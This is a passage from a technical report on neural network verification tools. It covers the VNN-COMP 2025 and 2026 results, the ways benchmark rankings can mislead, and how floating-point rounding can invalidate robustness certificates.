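At β = 0 this is the old bound of −1, and at β = 1 it is 1, the true minimum. Tuning the slopes would also have made this proof succeed, but it could not have helped with x11 > 2x12.

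All of this is matrix arithmetic, so a GPU can bound many subproblems at once.

The competition version of α,β-CROWN also derives extra constraints that cut off parts of the relaxation, splits curved functions as well as ReLUs, and uses MILP for some small networks. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the tool's developers describe a newer step that discards parts of a subproblem that are already known to be safe. This step more than halved the running time on properties about the stability of controllers.

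### PyRAT and other tools with zonotopes or DeepPoly-style bounds

Of the leading tools, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, is the closest to the original DeepZ. It uses DeepZ's sloped band for an unstable ReLU, but a band parallel to the chord for the sigmoid. It placed third in VNN-COMP in 2023, second in 2024, and third in 2025 and 2026.

PyRAT propagates boxes alongside its zonotopes and intersects their ranges, which removes the negative outputs that DeepZ's band allows. It can also add the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x to a zonotope, which together with the band give the triangle relaxation. To find a variable's range under these constraints, Lemesle and colleagues give each constraint a non-negative multiplier and tune the multipliers by gradient ascent, as β-CROWN does for its split constraints. PyRAT splits on inputs for small networks and on ReLUs for larger ones.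 It also reimplements DeepPoly.

The table gives the regular-track scores for 2025 and 2026. The 2025 scores use the stricter of that year's two rules for counterexamples. The highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

| Tool | Main way of computing bounds | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CROWN bounds with tuned slopes | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds with tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets, MILP | – | 2,278.6 |
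| PyRAT | zonotopes | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | over-approximation with clause learning from logic solvers | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | DeepPoly and CROWN-style bounds | – | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes, boxes | – | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, no splitting | – | 665.3 |
| ACT | over-approximation with batched splitting | – | 650.3 |
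| nnenum | star sets, zonotopes | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | sampling, no proofs | 593.3 | 450.8 |
| Agate | boxes with input splitting | – | 0 |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Agate scored 0 because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

Vibecheck came second in both tracks in its first year, with no wrong answers in the regular track. Wehbe and Bak at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the techniques described in this report. It produced 1,947 proofs, only 35 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

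### How much splitting adds

Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them succeeds. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what branch and bound contributes. The table counts only proofs.

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 118 | 121 |
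| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 161 | 387 | 418 |
| ReLUSplitter | 120 | 28 | 70 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 200 | 0 | 88 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 200 | 0 | 75 | 139 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 0 | 6 | 27 |

Splitting hardly matters on the first two benchmarks, because tuned bounds alone prove nearly everything that any tool can prove. On ACAS Xu and the sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN proves about two and a half times as many properties as SuperSimple. Hardware probably doesn't explain this difference, because these networks are small. But SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may explain some of its zeros on the larger image networks.

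The survey by Li and colleagues, which is independent of the competition, also found that complete verifiers had an advantage on networks with strong attack-based training.

Branch and bound still times out on some properties. To build the last benchmark in the table, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six networks trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. On a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it timed out on 14% of the properties.

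A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a VGG-16 network with 138 million parameters. The input regions ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

### What the rankings measure

A high score doesn't necessarily reflect tight bounds, because finding a counterexample scores as many points as a proof. SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, of which 1,007 were counterexamples, mostly found by its attack. α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by about 65 points in the regular track. About 39 of those points came from a traffic-sign benchmark in which no tool proved anything and α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples.

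Penalties for wrong answers can change a tool's ranking. On the sentence classifiers, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 86 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, which reduced its score there to 0. Without those penalties, it would have scored about 89 on that benchmark and taken third place, roughly one point ahead of PyRAT. α,β-CROWN made one mistake, on a benchmark that tests soundness, and scored lower there than Vibecheck even though it solved 59 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck solved 53.

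But the penalty applies only if someone finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs, estimates the range of the outputs and answers "unsat" if the estimate looks safe. Its developer says that these answers are unsound. In 2026 it still got full marks on two benchmarks, where it gave 79 "unsat" answers without proof. Sound tools gave the same answers. Since a negative total on a benchmark counts as 0, a bad result on one benchmark can't lower such a tool's score on the others.

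The benchmark of vision Transformers is harder to interpret. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark and left out images for which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof is unlikely to be exposed. No one has shown that ACT's answers here are wrong, but it gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 reported proofs lowered every other tool's score on this benchmark. Without them, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 instead of 61.5.

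Participants also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the one on the stability of a quadrotor controller, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances and the next tool solved 9. When choosing images for the Transformer benchmark, the team removed those that a simple CROWN-like method could verify, so a certifier without splitting would have little chance there. CORA's team proposed the CORA benchmark, but CORA came eighth on it.

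Teams can also tune their tools to the benchmarks. Wooding (2026), *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, sets a deadline of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final scripts, which leaves more than seven weeks for adjusting settings. In 2025, teams had to fix their parameters before the final test instances became public, so they could adapt to the networks but not to the exact images. NNV's team chooses a method for each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT's uses the same settings for all of them. The ranking therefore reflects what experts can achieve on networks they already know, and a new user may get worse results from the same tool.

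Ladner and colleagues want to reduce tuning in future competitions. In the longer term, they would like every "unsat" answer to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

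## Floating-point arithmetic: whether a certificate holds for the network as it runs

The proofs described so far, including those behind machine-checked transformer rules, mostly treat a network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of binary digits, so most operations round their result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow typically default to the 32-bit format. This format keeps 24 significant binary digits (about 7 decimal digits), while the 64-bit format keeps 53 (about 16).

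Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can invalidate a certificate in two places. The certifier's arithmetic may return a bound that is slightly too tight, and the network may compute an output that differs from the exact one. Even if the certifier guards against the first error, the second can still invalidate the certificate.

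### The order of additions

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Take the numbers 16,777,216 (which is 2^24), 1 and −16,777,216, whose exact sum is 1. If a program using 32-bit floating-point numbers adds them from left to right, the first sum is 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits. The format holds only 24, so the program rounds this to 16,777,216, and the final result is 0. If the program adds the two large numbers first, it gets 0 and then 1, which is correct.

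A neuron may add hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library. There are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. Libraries also compute convolutions by several methods, some based on Fourier transforms, and each method rounds differently.

### How DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding

Singh and colleagues designed DeepZ to be sound under floating-point arithmetic, and DeepPoly uses much the same method. Both store each coefficient as a small interval and round its lower end down and its upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value.

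For example, the chord above an unstable ReLU with input range [−1, 2] has slope 2/3, which floating-point numbers can't represent exactly. If a certifier stored a slope slightly below 2/3, the line would pass just under the ReLU at x = 2, and the bound would be false. Storing the two floating-point numbers on either side of 2/3 avoids this.

Interval coefficients complicate DeepPoly's back-substitution, which uses a coefficient's sign to choose between a variable's lower and upper bounds. If the interval contains both signs, DeepPoly replaces the whole term with a constant, the worst value the term can take over the variable's stored range. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can make the computed chord cross the curve when the input range is narrow, and DeepPoly then uses a box instead.

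Outward rounding also covers the network's own rounding if the network performs the same operations in the same order and format, because each of the network's partial sums then lies between the certifier's rounded-down and rounded-up sums. If the order differs, the network's output can fall outside the certifier's interval. In the example above, a certifier that adds the two large numbers first gets the interval [1, 1], but a network that adds from left to right outputs 0.

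DeepZ adds error terms that widen the intervals to allow for different orders of floating-point operations. GPUPoly also widens its intervals. According to Murray, who examined its code, it moves both ends of every product outwards to the next floating-point number before adding.

### What ERAN claims

The SRI Lab describes ERAN as "sound under floating point arithmetic", except for the LP and MILP solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly use. ERAN's complete mode also uses a MILP solver, though the lab doesn't list this use as an exception.

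*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) tests Gurobi, the solver that ERAN calls, on a system of equations with sines and cosines. For three of the six unknowns, Gurobi's value lay outside the interval that a rigorous solver had computed for a nearby solution. The differences were only about 10^−14 and the problem was nonlinear, so this is weak evidence about ReLU networks, but it confirms that Gurobi's answers are not guaranteed against rounding error.

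ERAN's claim also does not specify which number format the network uses. GPUPoly has a 64-bit mode and a 32-bit mode. Its developers say that each mode's guarantee covers a network that runs in the same format, with any order of additions. Murray found that ERAN always passes 64-bit numbers to GPUPoly, so users get a guarantee for a 64-bit run even if they deploy the network in 32 bits.

Even so, ERAN offers more protection than most tools. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, nnenum and NNV among the tools that assume that both the network and their own calculations use real numbers.

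### Networks that detect how they are run

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (June 2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued that no leading verifier they knew of can guarantee the safety of a deployed network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output despite the verifier's own rounding. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network computes with its own rounding, which may vary from run to run.

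Interval analysis and its variants are the usual protection against a verifier's own rounding errors, but Szász and colleagues prove that, for these methods, theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. In the three-number sum, for example, [1, 1] correctly encloses the exact result but excludes the 0 that a floating-point program can return. Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness takes far more computation.

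To test this, they built networks with a hidden part that changes the network's answers when it detects certain running conditions, such as a particular number format or order of additions. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to at least some of these networks.

DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono all gave wrong results for a network that behaved differently in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepPoly and DeepZ gave correct results for two networks sensitive to the order of operations but missed the problem in a third, so they protect only partly against reordering.

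The three-number sum also helps explain why the guards worked in one case and failed in the other. DeepPoly and DeepZ analyse the network in 64-bit arithmetic, where the number corresponding to 2^24 is 2^53. A 64-bit network that adds 2^53, 1 and −2^53 from left to right gets 0. Suppose the certifier adds the large numbers first but widens each term as GPUPoly does. The neighbours of 2^53 are 1 or 2 away, so the interval for the sum grows from [1, 1] to about [−2, 4]. This interval includes 0, so a proof that depends on the sum being 1 correctly fails.

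The same widening, done in 64 bits, fails for the original sum with 2^24 when the network runs in 32 bits. The 64-bit neighbours of 2^24 are less than 0.000000004 away, so the interval extends less than 0.00000001 to either side of 1. The 32-bit network's answer, 0, is far outside it because the error terms, which are the right size for a 64-bit network, are much too small for this one.

The wrong results from RefinePoly and RefineZono fall under the stated exception to ERAN's claim. Those from DeepPoly and DeepZ do not, and they contradict the claim unless it covers only networks that run in 64 bits, since the test used 32. The SRI Lab's documentation doesn't state that restriction, and many users would need to know about it.

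### How large the errors are in ordinary networks

Rounding usually matters little, as in the running example. No value in that network exceeds 5, so each 32-bit operation has an error of at most about 0.00000024. Together, these errors can change the margin between the two scores by less than 0.000003. DeepPoly proves a margin of at least 1, so the certificate also holds for the 32-bit network.

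A certificate can fail only if the rounding errors are larger than the true margin at some input in the region. This can happen if large numbers cancel, as in the three-number sum, or if the margin is almost zero.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found failures of the second kind in a network that was not built to produce them. They searched for inputs where a complete verifier's robustness claim was false. Their search used inputs chosen to lie almost exactly ε from the point where the label changes. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because their answers are exact and leave no slack to absorb them.

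A proof has almost no slack at the edge of the certified radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an adversarial example within the radius that a certifier had guaranteed for an unaltered test image.

Murray measured the size of the effect at ordinary values of ε, using an existing certifier that multiplies ε by a Lipschitz constant. This constant limits how fast the margin between two scores can change with the input. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and its implementation is formally verified, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

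Murray first searched for false certificates on three networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). In 32-bit arithmetic, the search found them only at distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The usual ε for these networks is between 0.141 and 0.3, measured as Euclidean distance. At those values, a search among images with the normal 256 brightness levels refuted none of the certificates for test images, though it could have missed some false ones. In 16-bit arithmetic, the false certificates appeared at larger distances, between 0.0004 and 0.009.

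Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, so a certifier that assumes real numbers cannot distinguish the altered networks from ordinary ones. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, but 24 of these certificates were false. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

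This evidence suggests that false certificates are unlikely for a normally trained network that runs in 32 bits, as long as ε is well below the largest value the certifier can prove. The risk is serious when the network comes from someone who might have tampered with it.

Tsao and Talbot also found that some current tools gave wrong answers on problems designed to test whether verifiers are correct. They took nine problems of different sizes from VNN-COMP 2025 and switched off the attacks that tools normally run first. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN reported two false properties as proved. PyRAT made the same two mistakes on a GPU, where it doesn't control rounding. Tsao and Talbot attribute these errors to rounding but didn't isolate the cause. In the competition, which penalises wrong answers, α,β-CROWN had used attacks and a MILP solver and made no mistakes on this benchmark.

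### Proposed remedies

A certifier could run its analysis in the same format as the network. Murray tried this with GPUPoly's 32-bit mode on five fully connected networks, including two for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. The table gives the share of test images that each method classified correctly and proved robust.

| Network | GPUPoly, for a 64-bit run | GPUPoly, 64-bit analysis with 32-bit error terms | GPUPoly, 32-bit mode | Murray's certifier, for a 32-bit run |
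|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 96.7% | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.4% | 17.5% | 0.02% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 3.0% | 0.02% | 27.5% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5% | 0.7% | 0% | 70.1% |

The 32-bit mode proves almost nothing on four of the five networks, because its intervals widen at every operation and the widening builds up through back-substitution. Murray therefore also modified GPUPoly to analyse the network in 64 bits while using error terms for 32-bit products. This version doesn't fully account for rounding in the additions, so it isn't sound for a 32-bit network. Although undercounting the error makes proofs easier, this version still lost most of its proofs on three of the networks.

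Murray's own certifier keeps rounding out of the main analysis and subtracts it at the end. It certifies an image if, for every wrong label,

m − Lε − E1 − E2 > 0,

where m is the margin that the 32-bit network computes for the original image, and L is the Lipschitz constant. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract E1, a limit on the rounding error at the original image. This gives a lower bound on the exact margin there.
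2. Subtract Lε. This gives a lower bound on the exact margin anywhere in the region.
3. Subtract E2, a limit on the rounding error anywhere in the region. This gives a lower bound on the margin that the 32-bit network would compute.

The limits hold for any order of additions, and the certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Allowing for rounding lowered its score by less than 3 percentage points on four of the networks. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, but using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised it to the 27.5% in the table.

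The certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The two tools' scores aren't directly comparable, because GPUPoly's regions were smaller. Murray's program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and it certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the program.

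Several other proposals use outward rounding. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* recommends it for computing certified radii, and PyRAT offers it on CPUs. Outward rounding can be slow, because the processor must keep switching between rounding up and rounding down. In Tsao and Talbot's test, PyRAT solved only one of the nine problems within five minutes in this mode. PyTorch, which PyRAT uses on GPUs, doesn't let programs choose the rounding direction. Tsao and Talbot therefore built JET, a solver that rounds outwards on GPUs. It gave no wrong answers but solved only two of the nine problems. By Szász and colleagues' argument, outward rounding alone makes these tools theoretically sound but does not ensure that their proofs hold for the deployed network.

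Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, usually written in C, where the number format and the order of operations are explicit. The ONNX files that most verifiers read don't contain these details. So far this approach works only for small networks. Murray reports that the largest network in one benchmark for such tools has 170,000 parameters, and that the tools solve few of the benchmark's problems.
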